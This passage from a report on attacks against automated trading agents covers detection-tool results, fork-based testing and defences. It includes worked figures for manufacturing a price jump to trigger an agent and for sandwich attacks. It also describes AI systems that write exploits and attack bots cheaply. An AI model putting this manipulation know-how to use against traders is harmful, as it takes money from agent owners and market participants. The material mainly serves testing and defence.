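In most of the attacks described so far, the victim's software worked as designed, which makes the weakness hard to find by testing the code. A code test checks whether a program meets its specification, a description of what it should do. Suppose an agent is specified to buy when a price rises 3% within a minute. A tester feeds the agent a 3% rise and confirms that it sends the right order. When an attacker later manufactures a 3% rise, the agent sends the same order and loses money. More tests of this kind wouldn't reveal the weakness, because they would only confirm that the agent buys when it should.

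*Clockwork Finance* introduced a tool for calculating how much an attacker could take from blockchain programs. The exchange Uniswap had commissioned a formal verification, a mathematical proof that code matches its specification, and the tool's model of Uniswap came from that work. The tool still found many cases in which someone could profit at traders' expense by changing the order of their trades. Uniswap's code was correct, but it wasn't designed to guarantee that trades would be processed in a fair order.

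### Are these just bugs in the specification?

A software engineer might reply that these are ordinary bugs, and that they are in the specification instead of the code. On this view, the owner forgot to write down a requirement, and once it is written down, normal testing will catch violations. There is some evidence for this. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) describes a tool that writes finance-related requirements for a program automatically and then checks them. It found 13 contracts with exploitable bugs, 10 of which other automated tools had missed. (A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain.)

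Tests miss these attacks because the specification is inadequate, and a better one would have to cover the market and the attacker as well as the agent. "Never lose money" is too strict, because honest trades sometimes lose money. "Never lose more than 1% of a trade to manipulation" is sensible, but a tester can't check it by examining the agent alone. The same agent may meet it in a pool holding 10,000 ETH and violate it in a pool holding 1,000 ETH.

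*Clockwork Finance* makes a similar point about combinations of programs. It defines extractable value as the most a given player could gain from the current state of the blockchain, using any valid sequence of transactions available to that player. Adding a new program to the market is safe if it raises extractable value by no more than a small, chosen fraction. The result depends on the state of the market and on what the player can do. The paper reports that pairs of programs rarely pass this test when one relies on the other, for example for a price.

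MakerDAO, a large lending program, does not take its prices from Uniswap. One study estimated that if it had, whoever ordered the transactions could have gained about $543,000 across the 20 blocks with the largest liquidations. A tester who checked each program against its own specification would have missed this risk, because the loss arises only when one program relies on the other.

### What seven detection tools missed

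The best evidence on how well existing tools find such weaknesses comes from the November 2026 study by Wu and colleagues. Besides 276 past attacks, which cost $524 million in total, they collected 91 weaknesses that auditors had found before anyone exploited them. They got these by reading 1,283 serious findings from Code4rena, a site where people compete to find flaws in blockchain programs. They sorted all the cases into four groups by cause:

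| What went wrong | Past attacks | Audit findings |
|---|---:|---:|
| The program trusted a price that was easy to move, badly calculated or out of date | 93 | 39 |
| The program miscalculated what its own shares, collateral or rewards were worth | 54 | 31 |
| Something other than normal trading changed a pool's balances or the ownership of its assets | 101 | 5 |
| The program traded without an effective price limit, or acted on figures it had not yet updated | 28 | 16 |

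Many of these cases support the engineer's reply. The largest group of attacks is mostly bookkeeping errors like the one in XDK, which a good specification would have ruled out. In the 75 cases closest to economic attacks, all within the first group, a program treated a pool's current price as an asset's true value. EGD Finance, for example, paid rewards in its own token and used a pool's price to decide how many tokens to pay. An attacker used a flash loan to distort that price and collected far too many tokens.

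Wu and colleagues then compared seven tools. They ran five of them on the 276 attacks and took the results for the other two from earlier work on a set of 95. Six of the seven also had results for 441 established projects, where any warning was a false alarm:

| Tool | What it examines | Attacks found | False alarms |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| SmartCat | The attacker's program | 139 of 276 | Not tested |
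| GPTScan | The victim's source code, with a language model | 134 of 276 | 54 |
| DeFiTainter | The victim's compiled code | 96 of 276 | 7 |
| PMDetector | The victim's source code, with a language model | 87 of 276 | 13 |
| DeFiRanger | The attacker's transactions | 69 of 276 | 0 |
| DeFiScope | The attacker's transactions | 76 of 95 | 0 |
| DeFort | The attacker's transactions | 50 of 95 | 0 |

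SmartCat had the best result on the full set, 50.4%, but it examines the attacker's program, so it can't be used until an attacker has written one. The three tools that examine transactions have the same problem. Among tools that a developer could use before launch, GPTScan did best, with 48.6%. Some misses had practical causes. SmartCat failed to analyse 36 cases, mostly because the attacker's program no longer existed, and GPTScan and PMDetector often lacked the victim's source code.

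Most of the other misses happened because the tools look for familiar patterns. In the attack on MetaLend, a lending program, the attacker forced ETH into a contract that issued shares in its holdings. This made each share appear to be worth more, so the attacker could borrow far too much against a few of them. SmartCat missed this because its patterns mostly describe trading in pools. DeFiTainter checks whether manipulated values reach certain risky operations, such as token transfers, but here the manipulated value only changed an exchange rate in the program's internal accounts.

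GPTScan missed an attack on a project called WSM, which sold tokens at a price based on an exchange's current quote. An attacker could manipulate that quote. GPTScan extracted 13 functions from the program and filtered them by name and keyword before passing any to its language model, GPT-4o. The function that fetched the price didn't match the filter, so the model never received it. A better model would have missed the attack for the same reason.

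The false alarms show the opposite weakness. For example, a tool would detect that an outside price affected a payment without determining whether an attacker could move that price or profit from moving it. That requires market data that is not in the code.

Developers of detection tools have often reported much better results on narrower sets of cases. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026) reports that its tool caught 92% of vulnerable contracts, but the test included only 52, covering four patterns. SmartCat's paper, *Following Devils' Footprint* (2025), excludes attacks that exploit a flaw in the victim's design. Wu and colleagues found that just two of their eleven detailed types made up 48% to 81% of the cases in six earlier test sets.

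### What carries over to trading agents

The attacks in this study targeted protocols, which are public programs that anyone can call and inspect. A trading agent usually runs on its owner's computer and decides for itself when to trade, so the tools in the table can't be applied directly to it. Several types of weakness also don't apply, because an agent doesn't issue shares or keep a pool's accounts.

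Three types do carry over to agents. Like EGD Finance, an agent can treat a pool's current price as an asset's value. It can trade without an effective limit on the price it pays. It can also act on old figures, as a lending program called Kashi did when it approved a loan using a stored exchange rate and updated the rate only afterwards. An agent that spends four minutes deciding can likewise end up acting on old figures.

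A missing price limit is visible in the code, and GPTScan found 10 of the 13 cases of this type that it could analyse. But whether an existing limit is tight enough depends on the market, so the code alone doesn't show it.

### Why a backtest is not enough

Developers usually test a trading agent with a backtest, in which it trades on recorded market data. A backtest can show that a strategy would have lost money even in an undisturbed market. It reveals little about an agent's vulnerability to economic attacks, because the recorded market does not respond to the agent and nobody in it is trying to exploit the agent.

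Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, measured what difference other traders' reactions make. They replayed about eight minutes of real orders for one stock and inserted an order to buy twice as many shares as were available at the best offer. They repeated this 100 times, starting at different moments. On average, the price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path. The recorded traders could not react to the purchase, so their orders continued as if it had never happened.

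The researchers then placed a similar order in a simulated market with 100 simple traders. They ran each simulation with and without the large order, using the same random numbers, so any difference between the two runs came from the order. This time the price settled at a new level. The traders' holdings had changed, and so had the prices they were willing to pay. Some traders also adjusted their offers to the new prices. Balch and colleagues could not establish which method was more realistic, but the lasting effect fitted earlier research on price impact better.

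Adding an attacker's orders to a recording therefore gives unreliable results. The recorded traders would undo the attacker's push on the price whether or not real traders would have, and trend followers would not join in, though they might have in a real market. The attack could look more expensive or less damaging than it is.

Backtests often leave out much simpler costs too. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 studies in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*. Trading costs were relevant to 14 of them, but seven of those accounted for the costs only partly and seven not at all. They cite an attempt to reproduce the results of the popular TradingAgents design, in which including costs lowered the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, from 0.43 to 0.22.

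The absence of an attacker is harder to fix with better data. Recorded market data may contain manipulation aimed at other traders, but no trader in it had studied this agent, which usually did not exist when the data was recorded. That is why the agent from the opening section that bought on price jumps would pass a backtest.

Some testers edit the recorded data to imitate an attack. *TraderBench* (2026) does this to test crypto-trading agents against four progressive stages of market manipulation. Such tests show how an agent responds to a strange price, but not whether anyone could afford to create that price, because editing a file costs nothing.

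### Trading against an attacker on a copied blockchain

A tester can copy a live blockchain as it stood at a particular moment and run the copy, called a fork, privately. The fork contains the real programs, pools and balances, and the tester can give an attacker any amount of money to trade with. Each trade changes the pool's price as it would on the real blockchain, so the attacker has to pay each time it moves the price.

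Xiao, Killian and colleagues used forks to test whether AI models could exploit blockchain programs. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, an AI agent received a fork, a million coins of the blockchain's own currency and an hour to write an attack. The agent succeeded if it ended with at least 0.1 more coins than it started with. Together, ten models exploited 207 of the contracts.

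In October 2025, the researchers ran two of the models on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new weaknesses, with attacks worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts once cost $3,476. Both weaknesses were coding errors, not economic ones, but the same set-up would work against a trading agent. The tester would need to give the attacker less than a million ETH, since very few people have that much.

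*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) points out that a fork's main limitation is that it doesn't reproduce how other people would react. The pools respond to the attacker's trades, but the arbitrageurs who would normally restore the price are missing unless the tester adds them.

### Searching for profitable attacks

A tester who tries only known attacks will miss new ones, so several research groups have automated the search. The tool in *Clockwork Finance* doesn't need a description of what an attack looks like. It starts from mathematical models of the programs, the state of the blockchain and a list of waiting transactions. It can reorder or drop transactions and insert new trades of unspecified size. It searches the possible sequences and produces either the most profitable one or a proof that nobody could gain more than a given amount.

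In one historical case, a trader made 76 ETH from a price difference between two exchanges, but the tool found that 123 ETH had been available. The researchers estimated from a random sample of blocks that traders on three exchanges were exposed to about $56 million of extractable value a month in early 2021.

Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, but it covers only one state of the market, and the work grows very quickly with the number of transactions. Nine transactions can occur in 362,880 orders, and ten in more than 3.6 million. The researchers checked every order for up to nine transactions and sampled 400,000 orders beyond that. Sampling worked fairly well in blocks small enough to check, where trying 1% of the orders usually found about 70% of the available value.

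Newer systems use language models to write attacks and then run them. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes A1, which looks for exploits by itself and confirms that they are profitable on real blockchain states. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt to Pwn* that the models of the time could often exploit a single contract but were weak at attacks involving several. This gap is serious because an economic attack usually involves at least a pool and a victim.

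*EvoPoC* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) largely closed the gap between recognising a weakness and exploiting it. The researchers gave GPT-5 a token whose fee handling let an attacker distort the token's price in a pool. The model recognised the weakness in all five attempts but never produced a working attack. When the researchers also supplied organised notes on how such programs work, how they fail and which steps attackers use, it succeeded in four attempts out of five.

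The full EvoPoC system checks each planned attack in two stages. It first uses a logic solver to establish whether the program can reach the necessary steps, then simulates the movement of money to see whether the attacker profits. EvoPoC reproduced 85 of 88 past attacks, about twice as many as A1. It also found 21 previously unknown flaws, 16 of which developers have acknowledged or fixed. These new flaws are better evidence of its ability, because the training data for its underlying models may have included descriptions of the past attacks.

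*EVAGE* (Wen, Cai and colleagues, September 2026) describes the system most relevant to trading agents, because it targets other people's trades instead of flaws in contracts. Its AI agents write and improve bots that carry out sandwich attacks and arbitrage. The system tests each version on forks of past blocks, identifies the part that failed, and sends that part back for repair. On Ethereum, it found five new variants of known strategies, which earned between 1.02 and 15.97 times as much as the originals. Creating and adapting the bots cost less than $60 in model fees.

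These profit estimates are probably too high, because rival bots in the past blocks could not react to EVAGE's trades. That matters less to a defender. The owner of a trading agent could add the agent's orders to the same blocks and have such a system look for ways to exploit them. If the system can find an exploit for $60, an attacker could find it for the same amount.

### Simulated markets for order-book traders

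Testers cannot copy the Nasdaq exchange as they can a blockchain, because the traders' rules are private. To test agents that use order books, they have to simulate the other traders, as Gu and colleagues did in their spoofing experiments. *TradeFM* (2026) describes a newer kind of simulator, in which a model trained on real trading generates orders that respond to the tested agent's actions. Its developers propose it for stress tests, and it would provide a more realistic background than 100 simple traders.

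The simulation must still include an attacker. *Conceptualization and experimentation of asset market with price manipulation* (2026) describes a market of 13 simulated traders, one of which is a manipulator that the experimenter can remove. Comparing runs with and without the manipulator directly measures the harm it causes.

A tester can also train an adversary. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025), a trained program controlled features of the market while a market-making agent traded in it. One agent that had never trained under these conditions earned more with the adversary in control than in the fixed market. An adversary that sets market conditions directly is therefore not necessarily a difficult opponent. It also differs from an attacker, who must trade to change the market and wants to profit.

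### A test for one agent

Take an agent that spends 100,000 USDC on ETH whenever a pool's price has risen by at least 3% within a minute. It accepts at most 1% less ETH than the pool quotes when it decides to buy. ETH trades at 2,000 USDC elsewhere. A test on a forked blockchain could work like this:

- Market depth: the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges a 0.3% fee. The tester repeats everything with a pool half as large, to represent a quiet night, and one ten times as large.
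- The attacker's capital: up to 200,000 USDC.
- The attacker's powers: it knows the agent's rule and can trade immediately before and after the agent. It cannot touch the agent's code, data feed or instructions.
- Other traders: an arbitrageur returns the price to 2,000, sometimes before the attacker has sold.
- What the tester varies: the depth of the pool, the size of the push, and how often the arbitrageur gets in first.
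- The agent's worst loss: the tester runs each case with and without the attacker, values the agent's holdings at the outside price, and records the largest difference.
- The attacker's net profit: what it has at the end minus what it started with, after pool fees, loan fees, network fees and any payment for a place in the block.
- Pass criterion: the agent never loses more than $1,000 to the attacker, and the attacker does not make money on average in any setting.

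The pool's formula gives the results in advance, apart from loan fees, network fees and payments for a place in the block. Without an attacker, the price stays at 2,000 and the agent doesn't trade. With one, the amounts in USDC are as follows:

| ETH in the pool | Attacker spends | Price rise | Agent's loss | Attacker's result if it sells first | Attacker's result if the arbitrageur sells first | Success rate needed to break even |
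|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 14,910 | 3% | 11,860 | +2,950 | −260 | 8% |
| 500 | 200,000 | 44% | 36,040 | +30,320 | −33,750 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 29,820 | 3% | 7,740 | +2,790 | −530 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 200,000 | 21% | 21,150 | +16,490 | −18,680 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 2% | 0 | −1,190 | −2,570 | Impossible |

The agent fails in the two smaller pools. Its 1% limit never stops a purchase, because the agent measures the limit from the price the attacker has already raised.

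The attacker's profit depends on the size of the push as well as the depth of the pool. Suppose the attacker manages to sell first half the time. In the 1,000-ETH pool, the attacker loses about $1,100 on average by spending the full 200,000 USDC, but earns about $1,130 by spending 29,820 USDC. A tester who tried only the larger amount might conclude that the attack isn't worth attempting.

The pass criterion covers both the attacker's profit and the agent's loss. The attacker's profit indicates whether anyone is likely to try the attack. But the agent loses $21,150 to the large push even if an arbitrageur then takes that profit, so the owner also needs a limit on the loss.

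The agent passes in the largest pool only because the attacker's budget is limited. An attacker with 298,230 USDC could raise the price by 3% there too, and would make money by selling first at least 82% of the time. A tester should therefore report the budget along with the result.

A test can misjudge an attack's profit by miscounting the attacker's costs. *Sunk Slippage Is Not a General Cost* (Kou and Shen, 2026) studied the code of 901 past exploits, including 149 that manipulated prices. In about half of those 149, the attacker reversed the trade that moved the price through the same pool and so recovered most of its cost. Only ten definitely left the attacker bearing that cost. A test that always counted half of the price impact as a loss would have classed 5 of 13 profitable attacks as unprofitable. It is also easy to overstate profit, because test software can give the attacker free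 money and so leave out the fee for borrowing it.

### What passing would not establish

A passing test result holds only for market conditions like those in the test. In Kou and Shen's example, an attack on a program called Burner earned about $6,000 after costs using a pool worth $1.28 million. By their calculation, the same attack would have earned about $1,000 in a pool worth $5 million and nothing in one worth $8.9 million. So if investors withdraw their money from a pool, an agent that passed last month may be worth attacking today, even though its code hasn't changed.

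Testers also assume how quickly arbitrageurs will correct a price. They can estimate the usual speed in a given pool from past data, but an attacker can wait for an hour when arbitrageurs are slow.

The calculation also covers only the simulated market. An attacker who has bet on ETH's price elsewhere might accept an $18,680 loss in the pool to profit from that bet. If other people's agents follow the same 3% rule, one push to the price could trigger them all, and the owner of a single agent can't know how many there are.

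A failed search also doesn't prove that no attack exists. The test above covers a single push followed by a single sale, while the traders in Oslo needed a long series of small purchases to exploit Timber Hill's robot. An automated search covers more possibilities, and an exhaustive one covers every possibility for a handful of transactions, but neither covers everything a patient attacker could do over a week.

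An agent built on a language model is even harder to test because it may respond differently to the same prices each time it runs. The tester has to run every case many times, and repeat the whole test whenever the provider replaces the model.

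## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The agent tested in the last section lost 7,740 USDC to a 3% push despite its 1% slippage limit. It could have prevented that loss by calculating the same 1% from a different price.

### Slippage limits need an anchor

In that test, the pool holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, ETH trades at 2,000 USDC elsewhere, and the agent spends 100,000 USDC. What the limit does depends on when the agent calculates it:

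| Basis for the limit | Expected ETH | Minimum accepted | Offered after the push | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| The pool before the push | 47.48 | 47.01 | 46.13 | Trade cancelled |
| The pool after the push | 46.13 | 45.67 | 46.13 | Agent buys and loses 7,740 USDC |

This agent only buys after a rise, so a limit based on an old pool price would block purchases even when the rise is genuine. The agent needs an anchor, meaning a price the attacker hasn't moved, such as the price on a much larger exchange. If ETH has risen to 2,060 there too, the agent works out how much ETH it should receive from the pool at that price and buys. If ETH still costs 2,000 there, it doesn't buy.

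The calculation has to include the agent's own price impact. At 2,000 USDC per ETH, 100,000 USDC would buy 50 ETH, but the pool would return 5% less than that even without an attack. A limit set 1% from the outside price would therefore block every purchase of this size.

Programs without an anchor have lost a lot of money. *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* describes Warp Finance, a lending program that took its prices from the current state of a single Uniswap pool, regardless of how much the pool held. An attacker used a flash loan to make about $7.8 million from it in December 2020. Another project, Twindex, let anyone trigger a price update and accepted prices more than 50% outside the normal range.

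A sandwich attacker could still profit from a trade with an anchored limit. By pushing the price as far as a 1% limit allows, the attacker could earn about 980 USDC after pool fees. A 0.1% limit would cut that to about 98 USDC, which network fees might wipe out. But the agent would miss more trades, because an ordinary price move of 0.1% between its decision and its trade would cancel the purchase.

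### Several price sources

An attacker may be able to move the anchor as well, so an agent can combine several price sources. But adding sources with little liquidity can make the attack cheaper. Suppose an agent takes the median price of three pools, one holding 2,000,000 USDC and two holding 200,000 USDC each. An attacker can raise the median by 10% by moving only the two small pools, at a loss of about 910 USDC if arbitrageurs then restore the price. If the agent had used only the large pool, the same attack would have cost about 4,540 USDC, five times as much.

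The agent can fix this by weighting each pool by its liquidity. The large pool then has 83% of the weight and determines the median by itself. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* proves that these weights maximise the attacker's cost for any weighted median. A liquidity-weighted average costs slightly more to move by 10%, about 5,450 USDC here, but can be a weaker defence against larger manipulations. Once a pool's price has tripled, each further increase costs the attacker less than the one before, so pushing one small pool to an extreme price can be worthwhile.

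These figures assume that nobody trades between the pools during the attack. If arbitrageurs keep all the pools at the same price, the choice between median and average makes no difference, and only the total liquidity matters.

An agent can also discard any price source that differs too much from the others. *Exploring Vulnerabilities and Concerns in Solana Smart Contracts* (2025) gives the example of ignoring a quote more than 0.3% above the median. But an attacker can stay just inside the threshold. And when real news arrives, the first exchange to react also looks like an outlier, so the agent discards the most accurate price it has.

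### Averaged prices arrive late

Averaging prices over time reduces the effect of brief manipulation but makes the agent's price out of date. Suppose ETH falls steadily from $2,000 to $1,880 over 30 minutes. The 30-minute average is then $1,940. A market-making agent that offers to buy at 0.5% below that average is bidding about $1,930 for something worth $1,880. If it spends $100,000 buying ETH from traders at that price, it loses about $2,600, even though no one has manipulated the market.

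With a five-minute average, the agent would bid about $1,880.50 and lose almost nothing. But an attacker would have to hold a false price for only a sixth as long.

In a steady trend, the error grows in proportion to the averaging period. When prices move randomly, it typically grows only with the square root of the period. Quadrupling the period then doubles the typical error, but it also quadruples the attacker's cost if arbitrageurs keep pushing the price back. Long averages therefore suit decisions that can wait, but are poorly suited to a market maker's quotes.

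A lender that uses an average price risks liquidating too late. In the opening section's example, someone borrowed $700 against 10 tokens worth $100 each, and the lender allowed debt of up to 80% of the collateral's value. If the token falls steadily to $60 over 30 minutes, a lender that uses the current price can liquidate at $87.50, when the collateral is worth $875. A lender that uses a 30-minute average can't liquidate until the token has fallen to about $68, when the collateral no longer covers the debt.

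*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) therefore argues that lenders could use a pool's current price, because trading fees discourage manipulation. But fees seem a weak deterrent against a large loan. In the pool above, an attacker who doubled the price and then reversed the trade would pay only about 3,500 USDC in fees.

Other proposals are meant to reduce the delay. *Ormer* (2024) combines two estimates to predict the current price from past prices. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) describes pools that set their prices partly from an oracle. The oracle updates when the price has moved by a set amount or a maximum interval has passed, and the pool gives each report less weight as it ages. A market-making agent could similarly widen the gap between its buying and selling prices, or withdraw its offers, as its reference price gets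 older.

Attackers can get around long averages too. *ACon²* (2022) cites research showing that a manipulator can reduce the cost of manipulation by colluding with block producers. A producer can leave out the arbitrage trades that would have corrected the price.

### Smaller orders in thinner markets

An agent can make itself unprofitable to attack by trading less. In the example pool, capping each order at 6,000 USDC keeps it just below the size at which a sandwich attack becomes profitable. The cap also makes the 3% push unprofitable. An attacker who sells immediately after the agent's purchase loses about 2 USDC instead of earning 2,790, and the agent loses about 210 USDC instead of 7,740.

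The cap on order size has to follow the pool's depth. If the pool shrinks by half, so does the safe order size. *Price manipulation schemes of new crypto-tokens in decentralized exchanges* (2025) suggests that low liquidity may explain why sandwich attacks are so common among newly created tokens, where a safe order could be tiny.

Spending 100,000 USDC under this cap takes 17 orders. In a calm market, that can save money. If arbitrageurs restore the price after every order, the agent gets about 49.7 ETH instead of 47.5, before network fees. But at one order every two minutes, it needs over half an hour. If ETH rose by 9% in that time, the higher cost of the later purchases would cancel the saving. Half an hour is probably too long for an agent that tries to profit from sudden price jumps.

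Sending all 17 orders at once would let an attacker treat them as one large order. The owner therefore needs to cap total spending over a period as well as spending on each order.

### Private order routes

A sandwich attacker usually needs to know that an order is coming. Private routes send an order directly to those who assemble blocks, or otherwise keep it out of public view. In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) measured how well these routes work on six blockchains with some protection against sandwich attacks, from July 2023 to June 2026. They found no such attacks on Arbitrum or Monad, 1,889 on Base, 30,607 on Ethereum, 38,567 on Tron and 28 million on Solana. The attackers made more than $346 million after fees, nearly all of it on Solana.

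On Ethereum, the private routes seem to have helped a great deal. Attackers grossed about $622,000 there over three years and spent more than half of it on fees. By an earlier count, over 130,000 trades were sandwiched on Ethereum in August 2024 alone, most of them presumably from the public queue. The two counts used different methods, and comparing them properly would require the number of trades on each route.

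Of the Ethereum victims, 62.7% had gone through at least one order-flow auction. These services show pending orders to bots, which bid for the right to trade immediately afterwards, and return part of the proceeds to the customer. They forbid sandwich attacks but still reveal information about the orders. MEVBlocker mixes real orders with decoys and removes sensitive details, and MEV-Share reveals only selected details, but a bot watching both can match their records to pick out the real orders and combine the details. Blink shows complete orders to approved bots. The data show that attackers could have got the information this way but don't establish that they did.

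An owner may want to send an order through several services to get it into a block sooner or to earn a larger rebate. Doing so also gives attackers more chances to combine what each service reveals.

Attackers on Solana adapted each time someone closed a leak. Early on, half of the sandwich attacks were in blocks from validators with unusually high attack rates. That share fell to 2% after one widely used stream of pending orders closed and several organisations withdrew support from suspect validators, but attacks still settled at about 20,000 a day. By then, 96% of them spanned several blocks, and the victims were concentrated among users of a few trading apps. One app, Axiom, had switched on a protective setting for 98.5% of the trades that were sandwiched after the setting became available, but it covered only one of the paths an order could take to a validator.

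A private route does not protect against the 3% push, because the attacker creates the condition that triggers the agent's order and so doesn't need to see the order.

### Being harder to predict

A bot can sandwich a predictable agent's trades even without seeing its orders. On Base, three wallets spent similar amounts of ETH on a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot bought each token just before the wallets did and sold it just after, in neighbouring blocks. According to Heimbach and colleagues, it probably predicted the trades from the pattern. It profited on only 51% of its attempts and earned $206 before fees. An agent that splits a large order into small, regular ones creates a similar pattern.

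Varying the timing makes such attacks less reliable, though the front-runner in Fábrega and colleagues' simulation still made a profit. Varying the size can also help. *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?* (2026) calculates when an attacker can profit from an order whose exact size is hidden, which depends on the smallest size the order could be. If everyone knows that an agent never spends less than 100,000 USDC, an attacker can count on that minimum even when the agent's orders are completely hidden. Mixing in a few tiny orders makes a profit uncertain, but an attacker who can tolerate occasional failures can ignore them.

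Responding at random is a much weaker defence against a manufactured jump, because a failed attempt costs the attacker little. In the 1,000-ETH pool, a 3% push earns the attacker about 2,790 USDC if the agent buys. If the agent doesn't respond, the attacker sells the ETH back and loses about 176 USDC in fees. An attacker who can always sell first therefore breaks even if the agent responds to 6% of jumps, so to deter the attack the agent would have to ignore 94% of jumps, whether genuine or manufactured.

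### Limits outside the model

Some owners put a loss limit, a position limit or an automatic halt in separate software that can stop an agent without input from its model. These controls protect against unexpected events because they don't need to recognise an attack. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, halts and hard limits sharply reduced the damage from agents that sold together.

A loss limit also needs a reference price from outside the pool. After the 3% push and the agent's own purchase, ETH costs about 2,268 USDC in the pool. At that price, the agent's 46.13 ETH is worth about 104,600 USDC, so a limit based on the pool price would record a gain of 4,600 USDC when the agent has lost 7,740.

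Even a correctly measured limit only caps the damage. Suppose an agent manages 1,000,000 USDC and stops for the day after losing 3%. An attacker could repeat the push four times, taking about 31,000 USDC from the agent, and return the next day. An attacker could also trigger a halt to leave the agent holding a position while its price falls.

Outside checks also hinder honest trading. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that order checks reduced one market-making agent's two-sided trading by about 15% in simulation.

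Asking other models to approve each trade is a poor substitute for a hard limit. Na and colleagues found that a majority vote protects a group of agents only while compromised agents are a minority. If every agent reads the same manipulated price, they may all make the same mistake.

### Training against an adversary

An owner can also train an agent to withstand hostile conditions instead of adding rules by hand. Spooner and Savani (2020), in *Robust Market Making via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a market-making agent against a second program that gained whatever the agent lost. At each of 200 steps, the agent chose its buying and selling prices. The adversary could set the market price's trend, how often other traders' orders arrived, and how sharply their trading with the agent fell as its prices got worse for them.

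The adversary learned to push the price down when the agent held the asset and up when the agent had sold more than it owned. The agent responded by keeping its holdings small. The table shows results in an ordinary market with no adversary, for agents that received no separate penalty for risk:

| Training conditions | Average profit | Standard deviation of profit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 |
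| Random conditions | 66.7 | 11.8 |
| Adversary controls only the trend | 65.5 | 6.9 |
| Adversary controls only how often orders arrive | 66.9 | 13.1 |
| Adversary controls all three | 65.1 | 6.7 |

Training against the full adversary reduced the agent's average profit by about 3% and the standard deviation of its profit by 44%. The agent learned nothing useful from an adversary that controlled only how often orders arrived. That adversary made trading as rare as possible, which hurt the agent without penalising it for holding a large position.

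Some of the protection carried over to conditions the agents had not trained in. When conditions varied randomly, the variance of profit nearly doubled for agents trained in a fixed market. Agents trained against an adversary that controlled the trend had a better ratio of profit to risk than the others in both random and hostile markets.

Wang, Ventre and Polukarov (2023), in *Robust Market Making*, repeated the experiment with a different learning method. Their agent gave up about 14% of its average profit, more than in the original experiment, and its standard deviation fell by more than two thirds. They then let the agent stop quoting, or quote on one side only. It rarely did either, and the results barely changed. The agent traded only one unit at a time, so it had little to gain from withdrawing.

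More recent work has similar results. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making*, one agent did well against an adversary it hadn't faced, possibly because it had trained alongside an agent that had. The agent with direct experience still did better. *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data* (2026) describes a trading agent trained against an adversary that disturbs economic conditions. The agent can't see the disturbances directly and has to infer them. The paper reports better robustness and higher profits.

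Caution about large positions was the most consistent benefit in these experiments, and it should help against anyone who moves the price while the agent holds one. But the market-making adversaries only changed conditions within fixed ranges, and paid nothing to do so. None of them placed orders they intended to cancel, set a bait trade or learned the agent's trigger, so an agent trained this way could still be vulnerable to all three tactics.

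### What only a venue can change

An owner can choose an agent's reference prices, limits, order sizes and routes, but not how a contract settles, which price a lending program uses for liquidations, or the order in which a blockchain processes trades. If a venue's rules on these are easy to exploit, the owner can only trade less there or leave.

Changing the rules can protect everyone at once. For example, Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average removed most signs of manipulation from its five-minute Bitcoin contracts. *Cost of Manipulation in AMM-Based Oracles* offers designers a general test. The cost of holding a price at a false level for a given time should far exceed the most anyone could gain from it. A designer can limit that gain, for example by capping loans against a thinly traded token. An agent's owner usually can't even measure the possible gain, because other people's side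 positions are private.

The rule for ordering trades strongly affects sandwich attacks. Tron processes trades in the order they arrive and has said that this prevents about 98% of front-running. But Heimbach and colleagues found 12 bots there whose sandwich attacks were profitable between 74% and 96% of the time. The bots probably succeeded by getting their orders in first. *Equal Opportunity* (2025) proposes an ordering rule that reduces the advantage of a faster connection. In its example, a sandwich attacker's expected gain falls from $800 to $67, with a risk of losing $400, and the victim goes from losing $500 to gaining $233.

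Some designers propose encrypting orders until they are in a block. This would prevent many leaks on private routes, but an app that handles the order before encryption could still leak it. Encryption could also delay the arbitrage that keeps prices accurate and reduce the rebates customers receive.

### When it is cheaper to be exploited

Sometimes the best response is to accept a small loss. The agent in the opening section earned an average of 60 cents on each natural jump and lost $3 on each manufactured one. If an attacker manufactures 10% of the jumps, the agent still earns an average of 24 cents per jump. If checking an outside price let it avoid every manufactured jump, but the delay cut its profit on natural ones to 20 cents, its average would fall to 18 cents. On these figures, the check raises profit only when more than about 12% of jumps are manufactured.

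Many traders in Wang, Hoang and colleagues' spoofing simulations made the same choice when they kept learning from a distorted order book.

An owner who accepts some exploitation has to keep measuring it, because an agent that keeps buying gives the attacker a reason to create more false jumps. The owner can estimate what share of jumps are false by comparing each one with prices on other exchanges afterwards, when the delay no longer matters. The owner can then switch the check on once that share approaches 12%. A cap on order size limits what the agent can lose before the check is on.

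## Is it legal to trick a trading agent?

Three of the attacks described earlier led to criminal trials: the day traders' exploitation of Timber Hill's robot in Oslo, Avraham Eisenberg's trades on Mango Markets, and the Peraire-Bueno brothers' alleged baiting of sandwich bots. As of early December 2026, no conviction stands for any of these trades. An owner who decides that preventing exploitation costs too much may therefore not be able to rely on the law to punish whoever profits from it.

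The prosecutors in all three cases argued that the defendants used trades to create a false impression and took money from those who relied on it. The defendants blamed badly designed software. They argued that their trades were real, that no rule forbade them, and that the programs lost money by doing what they were built to do.

Laws against market manipulation fit economic attacks better than fraud laws do. Fraud normally requires a false statement or promise, but an economic attack uses real orders and real prices. Manipulation laws fit better because a real trade can still send a misleading signal or produce an artificial price.

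### Artificial prices in Oslo

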